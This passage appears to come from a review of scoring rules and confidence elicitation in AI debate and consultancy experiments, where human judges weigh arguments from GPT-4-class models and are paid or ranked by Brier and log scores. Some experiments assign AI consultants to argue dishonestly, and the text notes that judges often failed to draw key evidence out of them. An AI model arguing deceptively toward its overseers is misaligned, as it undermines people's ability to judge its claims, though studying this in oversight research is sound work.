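Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 partly because a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if her confidence rose by only two points. The arithmetic is correct, since an honest judge at 92% expects to score 0.07 more than one at 90%. However, a judge can't count on her confidence rising. If she expected the next round to make her more confident in answer A, she should already be more confident in it. She can expect her confidence to change, but the possible rises and falls should cancel out on average.

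This makes the required amount of evidence larger than two points. Suppose a judge at 90% thinks that another round is equally likely to leave her at 95% or 85%. The round would improve her expected score by only 0.02, so she should stop. If it is equally likely to take her to 98% or 82%, it is worth almost 0.06 and she should continue. A judge at 50% needs to expect a movement of about 13 points in one direction or the other. At 99.5%, no evidence could repay the cost, because even certainty would improve her expected score by less than 0.05. (These figures leave out the value of being able to buy still more rounds afterwards.)

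In human debates, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits of information per round, measured by the rise in the log of the probability they gave to the correct answer. This exceeded the penalty for each round. The gain in the other three settings was 0.01 bits or less, but judges kept accepting the penalty for more rounds, perhaps hoping that the next question would draw out a decisive quotation. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

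Judges in human debates tended to make the opposite mistake and stop too early. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had switched sides. The researchers suggest that reading another round took time and effort, in addition to the 0.05 penalty. Hourly pay would have compensated judges for the time, but it did not reward them for a better verdict.

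Letting judges choose when to stop may also have added to their overconfidence. A judge who updates correctly stays calibrated whenever she stops. But if her confidence swings more than the evidence justifies, and she stops when it is high, her final reports will tend to be too high. The experiment can't show how large this effect was, because every judge could choose when to stop.

### Reports that the debaters can see

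The debaters saw the judge's probabilities after every round. Michael and colleagues argue that the judge still had no reason to misreport them, because the log score is strictly proper and would remain so if applied to an intermediate turn. But they did not apply it to intermediate turns, so an early report affects the score only if it changes the rest of the debate. Otherwise, honest and dishonest reports lead to the same score, and the judge has no reason to lie or to be careful.

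If the debaters respond to the report, the judge may have a reason to misreport. The researchers scored each debater by the log of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, with no penalty for extra rounds, so debaters had good reason to watch the judge's reports. Suppose Nora is 85% sure that the shipwreck was an accident. If she reports 85%, the debater on that side may relax and repeat an old quotation. If she reports 40%, the same debater may go back to the story for stronger evidence. That evidence would improve her final score, and reporting 40% would not lower it.

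The published transcripts show no sign that judges did this with their probabilities, but judges did discuss a similar tactic for their comments. One suggestion from the feedback sessions was to confront a consultant with the story that supported the opposing answer, because this made both honest and dishonest consultants look harder for evidence. A judge who finds that this works in a comment might well try it with a probability.

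This possibility matters because the researchers used these unscored reports to study calibration. There were too few final verdicts to fill every bin, so they plotted the probabilities from all turns together. The plots indicated that judges reporting less than 90% were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. That may well be true, but the finding is based largely on reports that had no direct effect on anyone's score. Experimenters could avoid the problem by keeping the judge's probabilities private, scoring a randomly chosen turn, and letting her communicate with the debaters only through comments, though the debaters would then know less about which points still troubled her.

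### A scale that stops at 95%

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection of science fiction stories but fixed every debate and consultancy at three rounds, partly because judges in the earlier experiment, who could choose when to stop, had ended theirs too soon. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. At each turn the system generated 16 candidate arguments, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Judges read finished transcripts for some questions and could comment between rounds for others.

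The researchers trained 30 people from an annotation platform and kept 21 as judges, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations, without using the answer key. Each judge then received 47 questions and got no feedback after the initial training. This produced 953 judgments. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

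Judges reported their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. When Khan and colleagues dropped judgments with less than 75% confidence in debates without judge comments, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. If the accuracy of all these judgments was 88%, the ones they dropped must have been right about 77% of the time, because

(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 0.77

The threshold therefore separated kept verdicts, which were 94% accurate, from dropped verdicts, which were 77% accurate. The 95% threshold in the 2023 human debates separated verdicts much less well. The result also supports the researchers' finding that judges were underconfident in debates, since judges gave every dropped verdict a confidence below 75%, yet 77% of those verdicts were correct.

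The limits of the scale also affected measured calibration. An honest, perfectly calibrated judge might be 99% sure of 60 verdicts and 75% sure of 40. On a scale that stops at 95%, she has to report 95% for the first group, though 99% of those verdicts are right. The cap alone gives her a measured calibration error of 2.4 percentage points, all of which looks like underconfidence.

The ceiling also makes judges look less overconfident. In the 2023 debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. On the later scale, the same judges would have had to report 95% for all of these verdicts, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been exactly 7 points. Without a ceiling, the gap was between 7 and 12 points, depending on how often they reported 99% or 100%. Judges were overconfident near the top of the scale in one experiment and underconfident in the other,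 and some of that difference may come from the response form.

The lower end of the scale has a similar problem. In Khan and colleagues' data, confidence in the chosen answer ran from 55% to 95%, so a judge who had no idea which answer was correct apparently couldn't report 50%. If she guessed and reported 55%, she would be right half the time and look 5 points overconfident.

The scale can't account for all the underconfidence, because the judgments below 75% were far from its upper limit. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including who argued, who judged, whether judges received feedback, and who decided when to stop. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear why one group of judges was overconfident and the other underconfident.

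A ceiling does have the practical advantage of limiting the penalty when a judge clicks the wrong answer by mistake. When the researchers read the explanations for all 161 wrong verdicts, they found that some judges had evidently meant to choose the other answer. These slips made up 4% of the errors in debates and 3% in consultancies, or perhaps five of the 953 judgments. Under a log score, a slip at 95% confidence carries a penalty of 4.32, while a slip at 100% carries an infinite penalty, which would ruin the judge's average.

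Khan and colleagues also used judges' confidence to combine their judgments. They had between four and eight judgments for each question and format. A simple majority vote improved accuracy, and the best methods gave more weight to more confident judges, which raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Weighting by confidence works as long as confident judges are right more often than hesitant ones who hear the same kind of debate, even if every judge understates their confidence by ten points.

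### A verdict with a rating from 0 to 100

Both of those experiments asked for probabilities. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges decided whether a claim about COVID-19 was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers recruited 68 judges from 650 people who had answered a screening survey for about $16 an hour. Half of the judges had mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. After removing incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

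They measured calibration with the Brier score, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column again gives the score for always reporting the overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Always reporting the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

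Before hearing any arguments, judges were right more than 60% of the time but scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50% (lower scores are better). Debate improved their score to below 0.25. Consultancy pushed it much further above 0.25 but hardly changed their accuracy, so the score worsened almost entirely because of their confidence ratings.

Even after debate, judges did worse than if they had given a rating of 70 every time. By Murphy's decomposition, from the previous section, the Brier score minus the score for always reporting the accuracy equals the calibration penalty minus the credit for discrimination. After consultancy this difference was 0.095, so the calibration penalty was at least that large. The square root of the penalty is the typical gap between a rating and the accuracy at that rating, which was therefore at least 31 percentage points after consultancy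 and at least 15 after debate.

These calculations treat a rating as the probability that the verdict is correct, as do the researchers' calibration plots, which compare ratings directly with the share of correct verdicts. As with the similar scale that Carro and colleagues used, this interpretation is doubtful for ratings below 50, because such a rating would mean that the judge had chosen the answer she thought less likely.

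Other figures in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* help to show what judges meant by low ratings. The researchers grouped sessions by initial confidence, and the lowest group had ratings between 0 and 40. In the debate sessions of this group, 76.7% of judges were right at the end. Of those who had started with the correct answer, 11.8% abandoned it, and of those who had started with the wrong one, 61.5% corrected it. Write x for the share who started with the correct answer. Then

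0.882x + 0.615(1 − x) = 0.767

which gives an x of about 57%. The same calculation for consultancy gives about 49%. Judges with ratings of 40 or less were therefore right about half the time to begin with. If the ratings had been calibrated probabilities, these judges would have been right 40% of the time at most. They seem to have used low numbers to say that they were guessing.

A judge who uses a low rating to mean that she is guessing gets a bad Brier score. If she gives a rating of 20 and is right half the time, treating the rating as 20% gives her an average score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get for reporting 50%. An analyst could instead assume that 0 means a 50% chance and 100 means certainty, which would convert her 20 into 60% and bring her average score to 0.26. But that conversion also turns a rating of 70 into 85%, which would be wrong for a judge who meant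 70%, and the rating alone doesn't show which scale a judge used.

The choice of conversion probably doesn't change the main result. In the plots, judges were most overconfident at ratings above 80, where their meaning is less ambiguous and the alternative conversion would make them look even more overconfident. Both formats also used the same scale, and the 0.10 difference between their final Brier scores is large. It is less certain how far any single score lies above or below 0.25.

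How the researchers assigned judges to formats is a more serious concern. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore both selected and practised, with several sessions behind them. Their initial accuracy and Brier scores were close to those in the consultancies, so they did not start with better judgments of the claims. But they may have been better at using the arguments they heard, which could explain some of debate's advantage.

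The study also reports a "truth-aligned confidence shift", which weights changes in confidence by correctness. It rose by about 15 points after debate for both groups of judges. After consultancy, it rose by 7 points for sceptical judges and fell by 13 for mainstream ones. If a rating counts as positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong, this measure has the same fault as paying judges in proportion to the probability they report. A group that is right 70% of the time could gain 16 points just by raising every rating from 60 to 100. The Brier score is better evidence that debate helped, because it would have become worse if judges had only become more confident.

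Carro and colleagues used the same combination of a verdict and a rating in 2026, with 507 people in five set-ups. Each person judged only one topic, which kept one debate from influencing the next but left the researchers unable to learn how any individual used the scale. Two equally confident people might report 80 and 60, and a single verdict from each isn't enough to correct for the difference. Filtering by confidence still improved accuracy, so the ratings contained some information.

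Weighting votes by confidence helped much less than in the experiment with stories. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted votes, an improvement of about 19 percentage points in both cases. The percentages fit a sample of 72 groups. If there were 72 groups, weighting added two correct groups at each stage, which could easily be chance.

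Judges' initial confidence was also a weak indicator of who needed the debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy about four points more for people with low initial ratings than for people with high ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the COVID-19 study, judges with the lowest initial ratings were the most accurate after debate, at 76.7%, compared with 66.7% for the middle group and 70.7% for the most confident.

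### What each format can record

When a question has two possible answers, researchers can ask the judge for a probability in two basic ways. On a *full-range* scale, she gives the probability that a particular answer is correct, from 0% to 100%. On a *half-range* scale, she first chooses an answer and then gives the probability that she is right, from 50% to 100%. A full-range report of 20% for answer A is equivalent to choosing B with 80% confidence on the half-range scale.

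A half-range scale forces a judge who has no view to pick an answer, and her guess then counts towards the method's accuracy. On a full-range scale she can report 50%, but the researchers then need a rule for counting such reports when they calculate accuracy. A half-range scale makes a judge less likely to accidentally enter a high number for the answer she doesn't favour, because she has just said which one she favours.

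Neither format shows why a judge reports 50%. She may have learned nothing about the question, or she may have heard strong evidence on both sides. A scoring rule treats these cases alike because she has the same chance of being right in both. The distinction matters for evaluating the oversight method, because the advocates failed to inform her in the first case but may have shown her that the question is close in the second. Asking for a sequence of reports helps somewhat. In the Pashkov debate, the judge's 50% before the opening statements meant that she knew nothing about the question, while her 60% after two rounds was a judgment about competing evidence. Researchers would have to ask an extra question to distinguish the two cases at the end of a debate.

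Frequent reports near 50% can also make a method look well calibrated. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, AI debate had the lowest calibration error of the four settings when the researchers counted the probabilities from every turn. They attribute this to the many reports between 50% and 60%, where judges were better calibrated than elsewhere on the scale. The low error was therefore largely a result of how little the AI debaters had told the judges.

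If an experiment will score its judges, the safest of these formats is a probability for each answer on a scale that includes 50%, because it needs no conversion. A limit at 99% would avoid infinite penalties under the log score and distort calibration much less than a limit at 95%. A rating from 0 to 100 is adequate for ranking verdicts by confidence, but not for calculating a Brier score unless the form tells judges which number means a guess.

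| Format | How a guess appears | How near-certainty appears | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% divided between two answers | 50% each | Any figure up to 100% | Whether 50% means no information or balanced evidence |
| The same, reported at every turn | 50%, with the history that led to it | Any figure up to 100% | Whether the judge chose an unscored report for its effect on the debaters |
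| Probability from 5% to 95%, without 50% | 55% for one of the answers | 95% | Whether the judge is 95% sure or 99.9% sure, and whether 55% is a real preference |
| Verdict, then a probability from 50% to 100% | An arbitrary verdict at 50% | Any figure up to 100% | Whether 50% means no information or balanced evidence |
| Verdict, then a rating from 0 to 100 | Any low number, or 50 | A number near 100 | What probability the rating stands for |

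## Does paying judges by a scoring rule make their reports more honest?

None of the experiments described so far compared different ways of paying judges, so we can't tell from them whether a scoring rule made judges' reports more honest. An earlier debate study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), did change its payments partway through. Judges were given questions about stories, with two possible answers to each question. Human writers had written an argument for each answer and a counter-argument to each argument, all with quotations from the story. For some questions judges saw the arguments, and for others only the quotations. They could also consult the story, but had only five minutes for each judgment. They judged each question twice, first after seeing the opening arguments or quotations, and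 again after seeing the counter-arguments or the quotations from them.

The researchers hired 32 freelance judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges answered with a seven-position slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on each side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in the answer on that side. In the first two rounds, judges reported more confidence than the researchers had expected, so the researchers changed the bonuses to make abstaining more attractive.

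### How a bonus sets a threshold for abstaining

Suppose a judge gains a for a correct answer, loses b for a wrong one, and gets nothing for abstaining. If p is her belief in the answer she favours, her expected payment for answering is

pa − (1 − p)b = (a + b)(p − b/(a + b))

She should therefore answer only if p is above b/(a + b). For a threshold of 60%, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 1.5 times the reward for a correct one, and for a threshold of 75%, it has to be three times the reward.

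Parrish and colleagues also paid judges for abstaining. If abstaining earns c, the threshold becomes (b + c)/(a + b). The table lists their bonuses in dollars, first for a right answer and then for a wrong one. It also shows the range of beliefs for which each position has the highest expected payment.

| Slider position | First scheme (right / wrong) | Best for beliefs | Second scheme (right / wrong) | Best for beliefs |
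|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | +0.15 | below 57% | +0.20 | below 71% |
| Slightly confident | +0.30 / −0.05 | 57% to 62% | +0.35 / −0.17 | 71% to 76% |
| Moderately confident | +0.45 / −0.30 | 63% to 67% | +0.40 / −0.33 | 76% to 81% |
| Completely confident | +0.60 / −0.60 | above 67% | +0.45 / −0.55 | above 81% |

A correct answer at the lowest confidence level earned 15 cents more than abstaining under both schemes. A wrong one earned 20 cents less than abstaining under the first scheme and 37 cents less under the second. Answering at this level therefore paid more on average than abstaining only if the judge's chance of being right was above 20/35, or 57%, under the first scheme and 37/52, or 71%, under the second. Parrish and colleagues give these thresholds as 60% and 75% because they compared expected bonuses at intervals of five percentage points and reported the first level at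 which answering paid more.

The slider works like a coarse proper scoring rule, since each position is the best choice for one range of beliefs. But the ranges moved when the bonuses changed. A judge who was 70% sure would have done best by claiming complete confidence under the first scheme and abstaining under the second, and both responses would have been honest. The label "completely confident" was also misleading, because that position paid best from 67% upwards. Judges who took the label literally would have chosen it too rarely.

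### What judges did when errors cost more

When judges saw only quotations, abstentions at the first judgment rose from 8.0% to 23.0% under the second scheme. Correct answers fell from 74.8% to 63.3% and wrong ones from 17.1% to 13.7%. Across all seven slider positions, the schemes differed significantly (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). Accuracy on the questions that judges answered did not change significantly, and the arguments and counter-arguments did not improve it.

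In the case above, correct answers fell by 11.5 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.4, so we estimate that about 77% of the answers judges abandoned would have been right. This assumes that the questions were equally hard under both schemes and that judges had not become more skilful.

| What judges had seen | Abstentions | Accuracy when answering | Estimated accuracy of abandoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
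| Quotations, first judgment | 8.0% → 23.0% | 81% → 82% | 77% |
| Quotations, second judgment | 7.7% → 19.6% | 81% → 83% | 68% |
| Arguments, first judgment | 6.8% → 26.1% | 78% → 82% | 63% |
| Arguments, second judgment | 7.1% → 22.0% | 78% → 83% | 50% |

A judge who wanted the largest bonus would have abandoned answers she thought were 57% to 71% likely to be right. If her beliefs were calibrated, about 64% of those answers would have been right. The four estimates of this share also average 64%, weighted by the number of abandoned answers. The close match is partly luck, because the estimates differ a lot from one another and the study found no significant interaction between the scheme and the material that judges saw. Still, the match suggests that judges abandoned roughly the answers that the new bonuses made unprofitable, rather than abstaining at random.

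The bonuses may not have caused the change, however. Judges worked under one scheme first and the other later, and their instructions changed along with the bonuses. In a survey that 28 judges answered after the pilot, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought their task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The researchers then told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, and that nobody would be disqualified for abstaining often. That last assurance might have mattered more than a few cents per question to freelancers who had just seen half the pilot group lose the work.

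A later experimenter could separate the two influences by giving every judge the new instructions and randomly assigning the bonuses. The slider started at "abstain", which might also have affected how often judges abstained under each scheme. Zihlmann, using household survey data from the German central bank, finds that reported beliefs depend partly on a default set by the question's design, even when the incentives are sound. But the slider's starting position was the same under both schemes, so it can't explain the rise in abstentions.

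### Risk aversion and small penalties

Even a judge who understands a proper scoring rule may not choose the report with the highest average payment. Suppose Nora, whose belief is 70%, again earns $5 minus $5 times her Brier score. If she reports 70%, she gets $4.55 if right and $2.55 if wrong, so her expected payment is $3.95. If she reports 50%, she gets $3.75 either way. A *risk-averse* judge accepts a lower average payment in return for less uncertainty, so she might well move towards 50%. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, note that a risk-averse person paid this way may do best with a report between 50% and her true belief.

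How far her report moves from her belief depends on how she values money. If money's value to her grows with the square root of the amount, so that $4 is worth only twice as much as $1, her best report is about 65% for a belief of 70%, and about 83% for a belief of 90%. This can hide overconfidence. If only 83% of the verdicts she is 90% confident in are right, her reports of about 83% will look perfectly calibrated.

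The penalty for a small misreport is also very weak. Reporting 80% for a belief of 70% worsens the Brier score by 0.01 on average, which costs Nora five cents on her pay scale. She could easily care more than that about avoiding the embarrassment of looking indecisive. To make this misreport cost $1, an experimenter would have to put $100 at stake on every question.

Risk aversion and embarrassment push reports in opposite directions here. If a judge feels both, they may roughly cancel and leave her reports close to her beliefs. An experimenter who then removes only one of them will make her reports less accurate.

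### Paying with the chance of a prize

Hossain and Okui designed the *binarized scoring rule* to remove the effect of risk aversion. The judge's report affects her chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the amount she wins. With the Brier score, the rule works as follows.

1. The judge reports a probability that an answer is correct.
2. The experimenter checks the answer key and calculates her Brier score.
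3. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The judge wins the prize if her Brier score is below the random number, and otherwise gets nothing or a smaller prize.

The judge's chance of winning is 1 minus her Brier score. For example, a score of 0.09 is below the random number 91% of the time. Before she knows the answer, her chance is 1 minus her expected score, and an honest report maximizes that chance. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because only two payments are possible and she wants the best chance of the larger one, however much she values it. The table shows Nora's chances if her belief is 70%.

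| Nora's report | Chance of prize if "on purpose" is correct | Chance if it is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The argument works only if the penalty has a maximum, so that the range of the random number can cover every score. The Brier score has a maximum penalty, but the log score doesn't unless the experimenter limits reports to a range such as 1% to 99%. Judges must also have no other interest in the answer. For example, a judge who will get further work if her verdict agrees with the answer key has a second reason to care which answer is correct. No scoring rule, including the binarized one, can fully correct for this unless the experimenter knows how much she cares.

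In Hossain and Okui's experiment, people given enough information to work out the correct probability reported figures closer to it under the binarized rule, which pays in lottery chances, than under a Brier score paid in money. Each participant used both rules, so experience with one might have affected reports under the other. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each participant only one rule and still found the advantage. Earlier experiments by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, which Hossain and Okui cite, had given some reason to doubt that lotteries would help. In those experiments, rewarding people with lottery chances did not make them neutral towards risk, and worked worse than paying them money.

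### Showing people the payoffs made them less honest

A scoring rule can do better than the older one and still distort reports. To measure the distortion, researchers need to know what people believe, and a debate experimenter never does. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) got around this by telling participants the probability and then asking them to report it.

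Their participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw picked a red or a blue urn. The researchers told participants the chance of red, such as eight in ten, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the best chance of the $8 prize should have repeated the figure. The researchers counted any other report as false.

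Every group worked under the binarized rule and was told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they were given. One group read a description of how the random draws decided the prize and saw, for any position of the slider, the chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. Of this extra information, a third group got only the description, and a fourth got none. The table gives the share of reports that were false. Its last column covers the rounds in which the true probability was not 50%, and counts only false reports that moved towards 50%.

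| What participants knew | All rounds | True probability 50% | Other probabilities | Moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description of the draws | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy paid best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

When the true probability was not 50%, participants with full information about their chances gave false reports more than half the time, and these reports missed the true probability by nearly 17 percentage points on average. Participants who had only the statement gave false reports a fifth of the time, and their errors did not lean towards 50%. Half of them reported the true probability in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of the fully informed group.

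Another group started with only the statement but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. They made false reports 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. This is good evidence that knowing the payoffs caused the misreporting, since the same people became less honest as they learned them.

Nora's table shows why a judge might be tempted to understate her confidence. If she reports 50% instead of 70%, her worst-case chance of the prize rises from 51% to 75%, while her overall chance falls by only four points. One participant explained that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the $8 anyway. The temptation grows with confidence. For somebody who is 99% sure, reporting 89% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if they are wrong, and lowers it by just over one point if they are right. The distortion is therefore a particular concern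 for debate experiments, where high-confidence verdicts are the most useful.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain the false reports. The binarized rule should have removed its effect, and participants' attitudes to risk in a separate test did not predict their false reports. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fully informed group's false reports on probabilities other than 50% to trouble combining the two chances, because the calculator reduced false reports by roughly that much. Another 38% would have occurred without any information about payoffs, and the remaining 37% came from some other effect of the incentives, perhaps because participants wanted a reasonable chance of winning in either case. In another test, 162 people chose directly between the pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, and they also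 tended to choose pairs in which the two chances were similar.

Repeating a known figure is much simpler than judging a debate, but participants also gave two further reports in each round, for which they had to work out a new probability after seeing coloured balls from the selected urn. When the correct answer was neither near 50% nor near certainty, 11.6% of the fully informed group's reports were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% for the group given only the statement. So the distortion persisted when participants had to form a belief themselves, although the groups differed less in overall accuracy than in the first task.

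*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data with additional checks and confirms the pull towards 50%. This is evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one choice of statistical method, but it can't show whether people outside that laboratory would behave the same way.

Judges in the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues saw their possible scores on a bar graph, much as the fully informed students saw their chances, but were still overconfident at the top of the scale. Either the display did not pull them towards 50%, or their beliefs were even more overconfident than their reports. The log score's heavy penalty for confident errors should have made caution more tempting, but the judges had no money at stake and had practised for months.

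### How a pull towards 50% changes a comparison

A pull toward 50% that affects every judge equally still matters when an experimenter only wants to compare two oversight methods, because it makes differences between groups look smaller. If each report is 50% with probability α and otherwise equals the judge's belief, the average difference between two groups shrinks to 1 − α times its true size.

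Danz and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating an older study in which participants added up numbers and earned $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. In the new version, participants reported how likely they were to have finished in each place, and the binarized rule determined their pay. When participants did not see the payoffs, women's estimates of their chance of ranking first were 15 percentage points lower than those of men who had performed equally well, which fits the older study's finding that men were more overconfident. When participants did see the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher with only the reports from participants who saw the payoffs would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

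The same thing could happen with debate. From their task with known probabilities, Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved about 29% of the way to 50% when the true probability was 20% or 80%, and about 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. Suppose judges' average belief in their verdict is 80% after debate and 70% after consultancy. With the same distortions, their reports would average 71% and 67%, so a 10-point difference would look like a 4-point one. Their accuracy wouldn't change, because a judge who moves towards 50% without crossing it still gives the same verdict. An experimenter would then find that debate had a large effect on accuracy but hardly any on confidence, and might wrongly conclude that the judges did not notice how much they had learned.

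### Prizes for the best judge

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a judge who wants a good score, but a judge competing for a single prize can improve her chances by exaggerating her confidence. Suppose 20 judges answer the same 20 questions, all choose the same answers, and all are 70% sure of each one. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of the prize. If one judge reports 75% every time, she beats all the others whenever five or fewer of the 20 answers are wrong, which happens about 42% of the time if the beliefs are calibrated. Exaggerating makes her about eight times as likely to win and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0025.

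She could do nearly as well by understating her confidence. If she reports 65% every time, she wins whenever seven or more answers are wrong, which has a probability of about 39%. A single prize therefore rewards a judge for reporting either higher or lower confidence than the rest of the group.

A judge who has fallen behind has a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Suppose Nora trails one rival by 0.06 Brier points with one question left, and both are 70% sure of the same answer. If both report 70%, Nora is certain to lose. If she instead reports 90% and the answer is correct, she gains 0.08 points on her rival and wins. Exaggerating therefore raises her chance of winning from zero to 70%, even though it worsens her expected score.

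An experimenter can avoid this by paying each judge according to her own score, without reference to anyone else's. A single prize can be made compatible with honesty too, if luck decides it. With n judges, let S be a judge's average score, calculated as 1 minus her average Brier score, and let M be the average of S among the other judges. The experimenter gives her a chance of winning equal to

(1 + S − M) / n

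The judges' chances add up to 1, and none can be negative. A judge has no control over M, so she maximizes her chance by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting her beliefs. However, the best judge will often lose. With ten judges, one whose average Brier score is 0.10 has an 11% chance of the prize if the others average 0.20, so the prize gives her only a weak reason to try harder.

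A leaderboard can create the same temptation without money if judges care about their rank. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by average score, which might have contributed to the overconfidence at the top of the scale, but every judge saw the leaderboard, so there is no comparison group. Selection also creates the temptation. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, only the top half of the pilot judges went on to the main task. A freelancer who expects such a cut has reason to take risks if she thinks her honest answers would leave her just below the cutoff.

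### Comparisons with unpaid reports

The experiments on the binarized rule only compared groups whose pay depended on their reports. If this kind of payment distorts reports, the natural alternative is to pay people a flat fee and ask them what they think, which economists call *introspection*. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared introspection with the binarized rule and one other paid method on tasks where the researchers could determine the right probability.

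The other was a version of the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*. Nora reports a probability, and the experimenter draws a random percentage. If the draw is above her report, she gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Otherwise she wins the prize if her answer is correct. An honest report always gives her whichever option she thinks is more likely to win. Suppose she believes her answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If she reports 90% and the draw is 80%, she has to rely on her answer, when an honest report would have given her a ticket with an 80% chance. If she reports 50% and the draw is 60%, she gets a ticket with a 60% chance, when an honest report would have let her rely on her answer.

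Neither method improved on simply asking participants (introspection), and both took more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than introspection, while the other mechanism reduced accuracy by less. Skill with probabilities helped people only under the other mechanism. 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, which summarizes the study, reports that people who found the other mechanism difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate as a result, while those who struggled with the binarized rule did not.

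Earlier comparisons were more favorable to payment. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, though the measures of quality varied. *Belief elicitation* compared introspection with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. The paid methods did not differ from one another, but the beliefs they produced predicted participants' behavior better than those from introspection. In an earlier online experiment, reported in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) found no average difference in accuracy between paid and unpaid reports of known probabilities. Payment did make less-educated participants more accurate, and people on a flat fee were the most likely to report exactly 50%.

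People have at least two reasons to report 50%, which may explain why the last result seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh experiment. There, people who knew more about their payments were more likely to give 50% as their answer. A student who has studied the payoffs may choose 50% to protect herself against a bad outcome, while an online worker on a flat fee may choose it to finish quickly. Paying for accuracy gives the worker a reason to think, but it may give the student a reason to hedge. Burdea and Woon conclude that the quality of online reports may depend less on whether a method makes honesty optimal than on whether people understand the task and whether the payment makes them think.

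### Effort, posturing and plain instructions

This distinction affects how far the findings apply to debate. Repeating a given probability takes almost no effort, so payment can improve these reports very little, and a complicated rule can only make them worse. A judge in a debate may have to read thousands of words and check quotations against one another. Paying her for accuracy could make her do this more carefully, but none of these comparisons with unpaid reports involved judges who heard arguments.

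The amounts would have to be larger than usual, though. In the earlier example, Nora expected another round of debate to improve her Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. At $5 per Brier point, she would expect to earn 20 cents more. If the round takes five minutes to read and she values her time at $15 an hour, reading it costs her $1.25. An hourly wage covers that cost but gives her no reason to read attentively, so adding an accuracy bonus to the wage is easier to justify than replacing the wage with one.

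Payment might also reduce posturing, because a judge who reports 60% can justify her caution, to herself and to others, by pointing to the bonus. But instructions may do this more cheaply. Parrish and colleagues' judges had said they disliked looking indecisive, and telling them that abstaining was acceptable addressed this directly.

An experimenter could combine the two by paying by a proper scoring rule, telling judges truthfully that reporting what they believe gives them the best expected payment, and supplying the formula only on request. In Pittsburgh, one of the 60 participants who were given only such a statement asked for the details. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this as a general solution, because economists use incentives so that people will respond to them, and participants who don't know the incentives are responding to the researchers' word. The arrangement might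 also stop working in a long experiment, because judges who learn their score after every debate will gradually work out the payoffs, as the students who received feedback did.

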